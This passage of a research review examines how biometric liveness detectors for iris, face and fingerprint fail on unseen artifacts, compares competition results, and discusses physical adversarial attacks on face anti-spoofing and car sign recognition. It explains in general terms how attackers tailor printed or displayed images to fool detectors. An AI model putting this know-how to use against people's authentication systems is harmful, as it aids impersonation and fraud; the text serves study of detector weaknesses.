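LoRA lowered DINOv3's D-EER from 14.34% to 2.32% on the 2017 Clarkson dataset and DINOv2's from 17.24% to 3.53% on an earlier Notre Dame lens dataset. Anand and colleagues suggest that LoRA strengthens the features that distinguish the training attacks from bona fide images. A new dataset with the same attack types still contains those features, so detection improves. A new attack type may lack them, and the adapted model retains less general-purpose knowledge for detecting it. Shortcut learning would have a similar effect.

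LoRA raised the D-EER on synthetic irises for all five models but lowered it on diseased eyes for four of them, so the paper's claim that LoRA consistently worsens detection of new attack types is too strong. On lenses, the frozen models were already at chance and could hardly get worse. LoRA also worsened detection on some new datasets. On one whose only attacks were synthetic irises, it raised OpenVision's D-EER from 19.63% to 50.00%.

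To see what happens inside the networks, Anand and colleagues treated each image's features as a point in space and computed a separability ratio:

R = ‖μ_BF − μ_AT‖ / (σ_BF + σ_AT)

Here μ_BF and μ_AT are the average positions of bona fide and attack images, and σ_BF and σ_AT measure how widely each group spreads around its average. If the averages are 6 units apart and the spreads are 1 and 2, R is 2. A higher R means that the groups overlap less. The separability ratio drop compares R on familiar data with R after a change:

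SRD = 100 × (R_in − R_shift) / R_in

If a new attack type reduced the distance to 3 and gave both groups a spread of 2, R would fall to 0.75 and the drop would be 62.5%. A negative drop means the groups have moved further apart relative to their spread.

For unseen lenses, R dropped by 37% to 58% in the frozen models and by 79% to 93% in the LoRA versions. This supports the idea that LoRA specialises a model in known attacks, but each drop is relative to a starting value that LoRA probably raised. For example, a fall from 4 to 0.5 is a drop of 87.5%, while a fall from 1 to 0.5 is a drop of 50%, although the groups end up equally well separated. Anand and colleagues report only the drops, so the larger ones don't prove that LoRA made unseen lenses harder to separate.

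A high R doesn't guarantee good detection either. For unseen paper prints, R rose by 37% to 170% in all five frozen models, but their D-EERs were between 41% and 52%. R measures separation in any direction, while a classifier responds only to the directions it learned to use, so it can miss a large separation in other directions.

The same pattern appeared in visible light, where Anand and colleagues attribute part of the failure to thresholds set on near-infrared data. That could explain a high APCER at a fixed threshold but not a high D-EER, because researchers find the D-EER by trying every threshold on the test data.

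Adjusting all the weights was no more reliable than LoRA. On the 2017 Clarkson dataset, it gave DINOv3 a D-EER of 50.00%, far worse than with the frozen model or LoRA.

### From near infrared to visible light

Switching from near infrared to visible light changes the illumination, E(λ), and the sensor's response, S(λ), in the imaging equation. The artifact stays the same, but the camera samples a different part of its reflectance spectrum. The living eye also looks different, so this differs from an attacker changing only the artifact's optical properties.

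OpenVision was the only model that transferred fairly well, with a D-EER of 18.12% when frozen, but it still rejected 45.77% of bona fide images at an APCER of 5%. With LoRA, its D-EER rose to 47.71%, and it rejected 99.62% of bona fide images at the same APCER. The frozen model's partial success seems to have depended on the skin and other surroundings of the eye, because its D-EER rose to 41.35% when Anand and colleagues cropped the images to the iris.

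The visible-light images differed from the near-infrared ones in more than wavelength. They came from a new camera and new people, and 20,800 of the 26,000 attack images involved an electronic display, an attack type missing from the near-infrared data. A detector could therefore fail because of the display even if the change in wavelength didn't affect it. To isolate the effect of wavelength, researchers would have to photograph the same eyes and artifacts in both kinds of light.

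Adjusting all of DINOv3's weights reduced its D-EER in visible light from 42.27% to 20.98%, but the same procedure left DINOv2 at 50.00%. Anand and colleagues also trained the detectors on visible-light images and tested them on near-infrared images. The frozen DINOv2 had the lowest D-EER, at 32.95%, and the other nine detectors were between 47% and 50%. The visible-light training data came from a single collection, so this tested transfer from a narrow set of images as well as between spectra.

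### New lenses of a familiar type

In *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested a smaller change. They trained on bona fide eyes and some textured contact lenses, then tested on both known and unknown lenses, as classed by LivDet-Iris 2017, the competition their data comes from. Every lens is worn on a living eye, so the unknown lenses resemble the training lenses much more than a paper print does.

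The three networks have at most about 260,000 weights each and were trained on only 960 images. The threshold was set on another 240 images and kept fixed for both tests. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Network | APCER, known lenses | APCER, unknown lenses | D-EER, known lenses | D-EER, unknown lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-ABMIL | 36.04% | 66.51% | 35.98% | 48.71% |
| Compact-TransMIL | 34.82% | 53.62% | 32.67% | 40.87% |
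| ZACH-ViT | 30.58% | 47.69% | 31.49% | 38.87% |

The BPCER changed by less than two percentage points in each case, so the networks handled bona fide images about equally well in the two tests, but the APCER rose by 17 to 30 points on unknown lenses. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the APCER on those lenses was between 3.6 and 4.8 points, well below the increase.

These networks were poor detectors even of known lenses, missing about a third of them. Stronger detectors' performance might drop more or less than theirs on new designs. One variant of ZACH-ViT, which divides the image into smaller patches, did better on known lenses, with a D-EER of 24.87% compared with 31.49% for the standard version. But its APCER rose from 25.07% on known lenses to 68.49% on unknown ones. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero suspect that small patches make the network rely too heavily on local texture.

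Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also added noise, blur and compression to the test images, which together raised ZACH-ViT's average APCER on unknown lenses by less than one point, to 48.51%. Changing the lens design therefore raised the error rate far more than moderately degrading the images did. They report no optical measurements of the lenses, which may differ in pattern, pigment and transparency, so any of these could have caused the larger increase.

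### Masks, makeup and prints in face detection

*On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fisher Vector based Face Presentation Attack Detection* (González-Soler, Gomez-Barrero and Busch, 2021) cites work from 2013 in which error rates at least doubled on unseen face attacks. On SiW-M, a later collection of videos with 13 attack types, a detector by Liu and colleagues had an average D-EER of 16% in leave-one-out tests. George and Marcel then reduced this to 12.00%.

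Recent error rates are much lower. Yusuf and colleagues report a half total error rate of 3.36% on SiW-Mv2, the successor to that collection. They adapted CLIP with LoRA, as Anand and colleagues did for the iris, but also trained it to predict the features of hidden parts of the face. The half total error rate is the mean of the shares of missed attacks and rejected bona fide presentations, so it isn't directly comparable with the older D-EERs. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) uses a similar average of the two errors. It reports 1.34% on unknown attacks in an older collection, SiW, against 1.52% for the best earlier method, but that gain is smaller than the new method's variation of 0.58 points.

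A detector with an average error of 3.36% could still have a serious weakness. The 14 half total error rates on SiW-Mv2 add up to about 47%, so a detector that missed 94% of one attack type and made no other errors would have the same average. The samples are also small. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026) counts 915 attack videos in the collection, an average of 65 per type.

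Many of the types are also closely related. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) lists three kinds of makeup (cosmetic, impersonation and obfuscation) and several paper artifacts, including prints, paper masks and paper glasses. When a researcher withholds paper masks, the detector still trains on printed paper, so the low error on faces may partly reflect familiar materials. It doesn't show that a face detector would detect an artifact made of a material whose optical properties were new to it. Boyd and colleagues avoided this overlap by also removing related types from training.

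In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested five existing face detectors, without retraining them, on a material that was new to the detectors. They photographed 100 people and 28 stretchy nylon masks printed with faces. When people wore the masks, the average D-EER ranged from 1.95% for the best detector to 17.41% for the worst. Some detectors thus generalised well to the unfamiliar fabric, even though the phone camera and setting were also new.

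Each figure is an average over four copies of a detector, each trained on a different combination of public datasets. The standard deviation between copies was 0.94 points for the best detector and 20.82 points for the worst, which was larger than the worst detector's average. Testing only one copy of the worst detector could therefore have made it look much better or much worse than its average.

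Manasa and colleagues also put the masks on mannequins. The best detector's D-EER rose from 1.95% to 6.66%, and another's rose from 9.07% to 15.67%, while a third's barely changed (12.57% and 12.51%). Because the fabric and printed faces came from the same set of masks, the nylon's own reflectance cannot explain these differences. Manasa and colleagues point to the mannequins' lack of natural facial movement, but the shape of the head also changed, and thin fabric may let through some light from the surface beneath it.

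## Competitions and independent laboratory tests

In a leave-one-out test, the researchers who train a detector also choose the artifacts used to test it. In the LivDet competitions, universities collect the artifacts and other teams supply the detectors. The first competition, in 2009, covered fingerprints. Iris competitions began in 2013, and LivDet has also covered faces. In recent editions, detectors often missed artifacts made by a new method, but some also missed ordinary paper prints.

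### What entrants know in advance

A competition can have an algorithm part, in which organisers run the submitted software on stored images, and a systems part, in which laboratory staff present artifacts to a working device. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) reports that some systems tests also include matching. Clarkson University and the University of Cagliari, which run the fingerprint competitions, have never entered them because of the conflict of interest.

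The organisers withhold artifacts from entrants in several ways. According to Fei and colleagues, the official fingerprint protocol uses entirely different materials for training and testing. Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues (2023), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris) – The 2023 Edition*, describe how the iris competitions gave entrants less information about the test samples over time. Entrants knew the samples' properties in 2013, but in 2015 the organisers held back some brands of contact lens. In 2020 they added whole attack types, such as irises shown on an electronic display, and supplied no official training set.

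The organisers can also withhold information about the sensor. Micheletto, Casula and colleagues (2023) included images from two unnamed fingerprint readers in *LivDet2023* and gave entrants only bona fide samples from those readers.

In all these competitions, an "unknown" artifact is one that the organisers did not supply for training. Entrants with their own collections may have trained on it anyway.

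### The 2023 contactless fingerprint competition

Contactless systems photograph the fingers, usually with a phone. *Liveness Detection Competition* (Purnapatra, Rezaie and colleagues, 2023) tested four detectors on six attack types, two of which were missing from the supplied training set. The biometrics company Dermalog won with an average APCER of 11.35% and a BPCER of 0.62%. The table shows each detector's APCER by attack type.

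| Attack type | In the training set | Dermalog | West Virginia University | Fraunhofer | Anonymous team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper prints | Yes | 9.20% | 24.60% | 33.61% | 30.80% |
| Ecoflex silicone | Yes | 0% | 38.10% | 0.59% | 23.92% |
| Play-Doh | Yes | 0% | 18.60% | 0.65% | 0.48% |
| Wood glue | Yes | 0.10% | 26.90% | 1.90% | 25.79% |
| Latex | No | 0% | 34.43% | 7.39% | 64.00% |
| Synthetic fingertips | No | 99.90% | 12.70% | 98.00% | 98.10% |
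| BPCER | | 0.62% | 0.15% | 27.31% | 62.25% |

Dermalog's winning average APCER of 11.35% is a poor measure of how well it detects physical artifacts. The average is weighted by the number of images, and 999 of the roughly 1,157 attacks that Dermalog missed were synthetic fingertips. These are computer-generated pictures, which Purnapatra and colleagues say could count as injection attacks. Without them, the average falls to about 1.7%, and nearly all the remaining errors are on paper prints, an artifact type included in the training set.

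Dermalog's perfect score on latex is also weak evidence. The company had added its own artifacts, including latex ones, to the training data. The camera may have helped too. Purnapatra and colleagues list the Samsung Galaxy S20 as the only phone used for the latex images, and they do not list it for any living fingers. In the training set, the phone was used for all four attack types. A network could therefore learn to treat any image from that phone as an attack and catch latex without recognising the material. The other three detectors missed between 7% and 64% of the latex images, so they did not rely entirely on this shortcut.

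Even after training on 2,500 synthetic fingerprint images made by Fraunhofer's own method, Fraunhofer's detector missed 98% of the organisers' synthetic fingertips. West Virginia University trained its detector only on genuine images and had it look for signs of a pulse. This detector caught the most synthetic fingertips but missed more silicone, Play-Doh and wood glue fakes than any other detector.

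Every entrant had trouble with paper prints. In *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Priesnitz, Casula and colleagues point out that colour matters more in contactless systems, because most of them record colour images, and that a print's colour can closely match a real finger's. This colour match would be an optical reason for the errors. But a print also differs from a silicone or latex overlay in shape and surface detail, and the competition did not compare prints that differed only in colour.

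### The same detector on live phones

The systems part shows how much a detector's results on stored images can change in use. Dermalog's phone app used the detector from the algorithm part but took its own pictures. Purnapatra and colleagues tested the app on two Samsung phones, presenting living hands 270 times and paper prints 72 times to each phone.

Dermalog's BPCER was 0.62% on stored images, but in the app it was 24.07% on the Galaxy S9 and 43.34% on the newer Galaxy A71. Its APCER for prints rose from 9.20% on stored images to 11.12% on the S9 and 26.40% on the A71. Because both error rates rose on both phones, a different threshold cannot fully explain the change. The app judged four fingers together, while each stored image showed one, which may account for part of it.

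The winning app came from another company, Tech5. It had an average APCER of 13.04% and a BPCER of 1.68%, but it accepted 57% of paper prints on the S9 and 68.10% on the A71. Its APCER was at most 6.25% on each of the other four attack types.

All three apps in the competition missed more prints on the A71 than on the S9. The attack type was the same on both phones, so the camera and its image processing probably caused the difference. Purnapatra and colleagues also conclude that the A71, the newer phone, is better for detecting overlays, but the evidence for this is weak. Tech5's winning app missed two of 80 silicone overlays and five of 80 wood-glue overlays on the S9 and none of either on the A71, while Dermalog's app missed slightly more latex overlays on the A71.

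### New fingerprint artifacts in 2025

Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021) reported in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* that a new way of making artifacts had strongly affected the results. The 2025 competition, described by Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025) in *LivDet2025*, included artifacts copied from prints left on phone screens, alongside conventional copies from cooperating people. The organizers supplied no training data and asked entrants to declare what data they had used.

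Three teams entered detectors for conventional fingerprint readers: Dermalog, the company JIIOV and the Brazilian university UNIFESP. The organisers used one fixed threshold for all the detectors.

| Detector | Reader | BPCER | APCER, copies from cooperating people | APCER, copies from screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | Dermalog | 1.83% | 1.24% | 40.27% |
| Dermalog | GreenBit | 0.86% | 3.25% | 57.53% |
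| JIIOV | Dermalog | 0.86% | 7.12% | 46.21% |
| JIIOV | GreenBit | 1.83% | 6.61% | 48.84% |
| UNIFESP | Dermalog | 13.31% | 8.19% | 13.24% |
| UNIFESP | GreenBit | 2.17% | 15.40% | 28.07% |

Dermalog's detector was the best on conventional artifacts but missed about half of the copies from screens. Its training data included the company's own images from one of the two readers in the test, which may have helped it. Dermalog and JIIOV also both trained on data from the 2021 competition, which may have included examples of the newer method.

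UNIFESP used only LivDet data from 2017 and earlier, yet it missed the fewest copies from screens. On the Dermalog reader, this was partly because it also rejected many living fingers. On the GreenBit reader, its BPCER was close to JIIOV's, but it missed 28.07% of these copies, while JIIOV missed 48.84%. UNIFESP also differed from the other detectors in design, combining a traditional classifier with networks that were not retrained. Newer training data alone therefore did not ensure that a detector would outperform others on new artifacts.

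Several materials used for the screen copies were not used for the conventional ones, so the materials' optics may have contributed to the errors. Latex was used for both, and even with nominally the same material, the method of copying made a large difference to one detector. In the GreenBit images that Orrù and colleagues selected for a separate robustness test, JIIOV's detector accepted 8.44% of the conventional latex copies and 57.90% of the latex copies from screens. UNIFESP's detector accepted fewer of the screen copies, 1.33% compared with 4.47% of the conventional ones.

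The fixed threshold complicates some comparisons. In the part of the competition that combined detection with matching, Dermalog's program accepted 96.18% of attacks, far more than the table shows for its detector. Orrù and colleagues do not explain the gap. If the two programs scaled their scores differently, the same threshold would be much more lenient for one than for the other.

The matching results also show how many attacks would get through a complete system. JIIOV's combined system accepted 4% to 5% of conventional copies and 26% to 30% of copies from screens as the enrolled person. It also rejected 19% of genuine comparisons. UNIFESP's system accepted only 0.22% of attacks overall, but it was unusable because it rejected 99.69% of genuine comparisons.

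A change of camera can cause the opposite error, in which the detector rejects genuine users. Dermalog's detector, the only entry in the contactless part, had an APCER of at most 4.37% and a BPCER of at most 1.35% on two iPhones and a Galaxy S7. On a Huawei phone that was new to the detector, it rejected almost every presentation, genuine or not, with an APCER of 0.12% and a BPCER of 93.47%. Priesnitz and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their own tests, where the best D-EER with a new capture procedure was 15.04%.

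Fei and colleagues regard new materials as the most practical test because an operator can usually control which fingerprint reader a system uses. That is reasonable for a border gate, but a company that offers contactless recognition to the public has to work with whatever phones its customers own.

### Iris competitions

The early iris competitions used only paper prints and textured contact lenses. Czajka and Bowyer report that the best APCER fell from 9.98% in 2013 to 5.48% in 2015, while the best BPCER fell from 12.18% to 1.68%. Tinsley and colleagues give an average error of about 3.6% for 2017 and 29% for 2020. The 2020 test had new attack types and no official training data, so the increase does not mean that detectors got worse. Boyd and colleagues put the 2020 winner's APCER at nearly 60%, with a BPCER below 0.5%. They still consider the competition too easy in one respect, because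 it relies more on secret images than on unseen attack types.

For the 2023 edition, Tinsley and colleagues sent unlabelled test images to the entrants, who ran their own detectors and returned the scores. The rules forbade training on these images. The entrants did not choose the artifacts, and nobody submitted software or a device for the organisers to test.

Two teams won because the organisers averaged the APCER in two ways. Fraunhofer came first on the average weighted by number of images, and the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture (BUCEA) came first on the average that gave every attack type equal weight.

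| Attack type | Images | APCER, Fraunhofer | APCER, BUCEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper prints | 522 | 0.57% | 22.80% |
| Artificial eyes, and fake eyes with a lens or dome | 266 | 0% | 1.50% |
| Irises on an e-ink display | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Textured contact lenses | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic irises | 6,000 | 30.00% to 52.50% | 94.40% to 95.55% |

The range for synthetic irises covers three levels of image quality. These computer-generated pictures made up 88% of the attacks and dominate the weighted averages of 39.22% for Fraunhofer and 85.16% for BUCEA. On the 832 images of physical attacks, Fraunhofer missed three (0.4%) and BUCEA missed 123 (14.8%). Fraunhofer's low miss rate came with many more false rejections, at 35.40% of living eyes compared with 0.14% for BUCEA. Catching all four lens images is almost no evidence that a detector reliably catches such lenses, because the exact 95%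 interval for that result includes miss rates as high as 60%.

BUCEA's errors on paper prints are the more useful result because the team had trained on this type of attack. Its training set of about 74,000 images included prints from public collections and a set of its own, but its four detectors missed between 22.80% and 51.34% of the competition's prints. The organisers had used five printers, two print qualities and both matte and glossy paper.

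The matte and glossy prints come close to a test of optics, because comparing the same picture on both kinds of paper could show how gloss affects detection. Tinsley and colleagues report a single error rate for all prints, which hides any such effect. They make the test images available on request, so other researchers could make the comparison if the records show which kind of paper each print used.

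In 2025, the organisers tested newer textured lenses, partly because better pigments and multi-layered patterns make them harder to tell from a natural iris. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) reports that Dermalog's detector was 99.99% accurate on this task. In the leave-one-out tests by Boyd and colleagues, detectors failed almost completely on textured lenses, but they had been trained without lenses of any kind. Dermalog could train on any lenses it had. Its result shows that a detector can handle lenses with modern pigments, but not whether one trained only on older lenses would.

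### What certification can establish

A certification laboratory applies a pass mark to tests of this kind. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test detectors and report the results, but the certification scheme sets the pass mark. Whether a detector passes therefore depends heavily on which artifacts are tested and how their error rates are combined.

Purnapatra and colleagues prepared their artifacts according to the biometric requirements of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. These requirements grade artifacts by how hard they are to make, from level A (easiest) to level C (hardest). In the competition, paper prints were level A; the silicone, Play-Doh, glue and latex overlays were level B; and the synthetic fingertips were level C.

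Higher-level artifacts were not always harder for the detector to catch. Tech5's winning app caught almost all the level B overlays but accepted more than half of the level A prints. Its average APCER of 13.04% does not show this difference. A laboratory that tested only overlays, assuming that artifacts that are easier to make are also easier to catch, would have missed the app's main weakness.

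The levels also do not describe an artifact's optical properties. Two artifacts of the same level can differ in colour, gloss and transparency, and a detector that catches one may miss the other. A pass therefore applies only to the artifacts the laboratory presented, on the sensor it used. To support a broader claim, the laboratory would have to vary one optical property at a time and report the APCER for each version.

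### Evidence from systems in use

Deployed systems have accepted artifacts in tests. Czajka and Bowyer note that every print in the 2013 iris competition had first fooled a commercial iris recognition system. This made the prints realistic, but their success rate cannot be taken as typical because the organisers had chosen only prints that worked. Boyd and colleagues write that printed irises could still defeat commercial systems almost two decades after the attack was first demonstrated.

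The 2025 iris competition included a task closer to everyday use, for which the payment company PayEye supplied a private collection of paper prints, e-reader displays and doll eyes. Biometric Update describes these as the most common physical attacks "observed or anticipated". The organisers found that the task remained challenging. The description does not separate attacks PayEye had seen from those it expected, so the collection cannot show how often real attackers succeed.

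An operator's own records have a more basic problem, because an attack that the system accepts looks like an ordinary login. A system that catches 20 attacks in a year has missed about one if its APCER is 5%, and about 30 if its APCER is 60%. The operator would need another source, such as fraud complaints, to tell these cases apart, and attacks that never lead to a complaint would still be missing.

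Published competitions also give an incomplete picture, because companies choose whether to take part. Eight teams registered for the 2023 contactless competition, but the organisers received only four detectors for the algorithm part and apps from two companies for the systems part. Teams could enter anonymously, and the one that did had the worst overall result. The 2021 fingerprint competition received 23 algorithms, while the 2025 edition received four. Dermalog was the only entrant in the systems part of the 2025 iris competition. Companies that do badly in private tests have little reason to publish the results, so the detectors with known error rates may be better than those in general use.

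## Physical changes optimised against a classifier, in biometrics and elsewhere

A detector may miss an artifact because the artifact is new to it. The vanadium dioxide films are an example, since Jauhari and colleagues did not use the detectors' inner workings to design them. A detector may also miss an artifact because someone adjusted the artifact to mislead that particular detector, for example by trying variants until the detector accepted one.

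An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) lists such alterations separately from ordinary spoofing with masks or replayed videos, but one artifact can combine both.

A classifier may tolerate random changes and still fail after a deliberate change of the same size. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixel values, and all the weights have the same size w but differ in sign. If every pixel changes by a small amount ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by

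ε · w · √50,176 = 224 εw

If every pixel instead changes in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 50,176 εw, which is 224 times as far. The ratio is only an illustration, because real networks are not simple weighted sums, but it shows why a detector that withstands random noise may still be vulnerable to an adversarial attack.

How much the attacker knows about the classifier therefore matters a great deal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know its inner workings and may rely on an adversarial example made for a different classifier. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* describes such examples as "highly likely" to mislead other models, but physical tests support this much less consistently.

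An attacker also has less control over a physical object than over an image file, because inks and films can produce only some reflectance values, neighbouring points blur together in the camera, and the lighting changes. To show that optimising the change against the detector caused an error, an experimenter needs a control made from the same material with a similar change that was not optimised. If a detector accepts 30% of the controls and 80% of the optimised artifacts, optimisation accounts for 50 percentage points of the acceptance rate and novelty for at most 30.

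### Why a liveness detector is a harder target

Printing a picture of a road sign blurs it slightly and shifts its colours. Neither effect helps a sign recogniser identify the sign, so an attacker only needs an alteration strong enough to still work despite them. A presentation-attack detector uses the same blur and colour shift as evidence of a copy.

Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, explain why this makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose a detector measures the traces that a screen leaves in a photograph and rejects anything above 0.4, and a replayed face measures 0.6. An attacker can remove all the traces from the image file, which lowers the value to zero. But showing the altered image on a screen raises it to 0.6 again, and the detector rejects it. The attacker therefore has to alter the image to offset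 traces that will be added later, and these vary with the screen, the camera and the angle.

This is also why digital tests are a poor guide to presentation attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who could send a file straight to the detector could use an ordinary photograph of the victim instead of an adversarial example, because the photograph contains no traces of a screen.

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls anti-spoofing the most difficult part of a face recognition system to attack. An attacker also can't avoid the anti-spoofing detector, whether it runs before the matcher or alongside it.

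The argument about repeated copying applies most clearly to prints and screens. A coating on an artificial eye changes the light directly, so the attacker doesn't have to copy an altered picture a second time. The coating's effect still depends on the camera's lamps and filter, which an attacker may not know.

### Two experiments with face detectors

Zhang and colleagues attacked a detector they had built by fine-tuning VGG-16, a standard image network. The detector classified 93.17% of its test images correctly. They had full access to the network and prepared the attack with the same phone model and in the same laboratory as the final test.

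The test used 160 images of nine people. The detector had rejected all 160 when the researchers showed them on a screen without the adversarial alteration. An attack succeeded only if the image passed the detector and also matched the victim. With the stronger of two alterations, 132 images succeeded (82.5%), and with the weaker one, 120 did (75%).

Alterations that did not account for the screen were much less effective. Five standard digital methods misled the detector in 77% to 100% of cases when the researchers fed it the files directly, but in 9% to 42% when they displayed the images and photographed them.

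Success also varied between people. With the stronger alteration, two of the nine people accounted for 21 of the 28 failures, while three had none. Because many systems allow several attempts, Zhang and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen images would succeed. For the person with the worst result, 12 of the 20 images failed, so the chance was

1 − (12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18) = 80.7%

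A single image of that person succeeded only 40% of the time. Averaged over the nine people, the chance of success within three attempts was 97.04%.

The matcher offered little protection, blocking only two of the 28 failed attacks with the stronger alteration and two of the 40 with the weaker one. The detector blocked the rest. Zhang and colleagues had expected this because adversarial examples do not generally carry over between networks that perform different tasks, so an alteration aimed at the liveness detector can leave the victim recognisable to the matcher.

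The detector was a fairly easy target. It was trained on attack images that were phone photographs of a screen, and on bona fide images that were frames from existing videos, so it could have learned to recognise pictures from that phone instead of signs of a screen. The paper gives no BPCER for living people in front of the phone, so we can't tell how useful the detector would have been in practice.

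Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues (2023), in *AdvGen*, tried a similar attack on more detectors, using both prints and screens at distances of 20 to 40 cm. They report success rates of 75.15% to 84.67% on ten published face detectors. In the comparison with digital methods, the physical success rate was 81.02%, although the abstract gives a best rate of 82.01%.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Patnaik and colleagues |
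|---|---|---|
| Detectors | One, built for the experiment | Ten published detectors |
| Test images | 160 | 300 from each of four collections |
| Shown on | A monitor | Paper, a laptop and a phone |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full | Not clearly stated |
| Physical success, digital-only methods | 9% to 42% | 23% to 41% |
| Physical success, methods prepared for display | 75% and 82.5% | 81% |

Both experiments indicate that an attack has to allow for the printing or display step. It is harder to say how general the AdvGen result is, because Patnaik and colleagues don't state plainly what their attacker knew, although they call white-box attacks impractical in the real world. Their general formula includes a detector's output, but the training objective they list does not name a detector.

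The number of physical trials is also unclear. 81.02% is not a whole number of images out of 300, or out of 900 if they showed each image in three ways. They mention running four detectors in a live app, so some of the ten results may have come from another set-up. Their tables also give no rate for ordinary prints and replays of the same images, so we can't tell how many of the 81% would have got through unaltered.

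Both experiments changed only the picture, not the paper, ink or screen. They show that a detector can fail when someone adjusts the pattern of light an artifact sends to the camera. They didn't test whether adjusting gloss, transparency or near-infrared reflectance could have the same effect. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) describes physical adversarial patterns as a less studied threat.

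### Recent digital tests of iris and face detectors

The more recent work on iris detectors used stored images and did not present physical artifacts to a camera. *On the Robustness of Iris Presentation Attack Detectors* (Sneh and Agarwal, 2025) tested five detectors on altered images of living eyes and textured contact lenses. The table gives D-EERs on images from the 2017 iris competition. The last column shows results for noise placed in the regions that most influenced the output of ResNet-50, which was not one of the five detectors.

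| Detector | Unaltered | Random noise | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-NetPAD | 5.19% | 11.41% | 0.00% |
| ViT | 7.78% | 38.38% | 58.36% |
| IPAD CNN | 15.13% | 24.30% | 20.75% |
| BUCEA Algo1 | 5.04% | 40.05% | 100.00% |
| HDA-IDVC | 59.08% | 54.27% | 53.88% |

The targeted noise severely degraded two of the detectors but removed all of D-NetPAD's errors. On images from another scanner, the same method raised D-NetPAD's D-EER from zero to 52.81%. An alteration designed with one network can thus affect others, but it's hard to predict which ones, or whether their errors will rise or fall. HDA-IDVC was already worse than guessing on unaltered images, so its results can't be used to judge robustness.

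The D-EER of 100% means that the detector scored every lens image as more genuine than every image of a living eye. Reversing its decisions would separate the two groups perfectly, so the altered images still contained a clear difference. Sneh and Agarwal also altered the pictures of living eyes, but a real attacker has no control over other users' pictures. The APCER on altered lenses, at a threshold set on unaltered images, would measure the threat better than the D-EER does.

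The paper's text also mistakenly attributes its highest D-EER for ViT, 81.03%, to the targeted noise. The table lists that figure under a method that shuffles small pieces of the iris.

Two attacks used a network's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects its output. The simpler one changed the D-EER by at most 3.2 percentage points for the four detectors other than HDA-IDVC. The other raised the D-EER of those four to between 36% and 53%, but visibly damaged the images. A detector that withstands one adversarial attack may therefore fail under another.

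The small iris networks that Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested were much less sensitive to noise, blur and compression. For one of them, Compact-TransMIL, the APCER on unknown lenses fell by about 1.5 points, to 52.08%, while the BPCER rose from 30.89% to 33.88%. These results may be consistent with the large effects of noise on ViT and BUCEA Algo1, because the corruptions were light and the small networks had less accuracy to lose. The researchers did not tailor the corruptions to any network, and they left adaptive attacks, which respond to the detector, for future work.

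A recent face detector seems to resist digital attacks better. In *MS-MFAD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that takes images and text, training it to explain which parts of a face look fake. They report that two white-box attacks lowered its accuracy by only 3.2%. Moving to new datasets lowered its performance by up to 11.62%, although the two figures may not use the same measure.

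The attacks on this model were digital too. Such attacks normally keep the change to each pixel small, while a new coating or a glossy surface can change many pixels by a large amount. Resistance to these attacks is therefore not evidence that the model resists changes in coating or gloss.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Outside biometrics, road signs offer the best comparison between published attacks and commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently mislead one commercial car's recognition system, but later measurements suggest that this result was not typical.

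In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attack methods on four recent car models. The methods changed the pattern on a stop sign or speed-limit sign, and so its reflectance in visible light, to hide the sign from the car. The attacker did not know how the cars' software worked and had to use alterations designed with publicly available networks.

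The researchers drove each car towards the sign at up to 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres away. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in all 15 runs. The researchers tested 30 combinations of method, public network, car and sign, three times each. The car recognised the altered sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested how well the attacks carried over to other research networks.

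One of the three methods had earlier worked on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the methods because the original programs were not public. But a faulty copy is unlikely to explain the failure, since the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks they were designed for.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remembered signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still had it in memory a minute later, until they drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration has to work at every moment of the approach. If it works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the chance that it works at all ten is only

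0.9¹⁰ = 35%

Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on this basis. The success rates of some attacks fell from an apparent 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

Memory can't explain everything, because the one car without it also recognised the altered sign in all six of its combinations, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Differences between the commercial software and the public networks probably also mattered.

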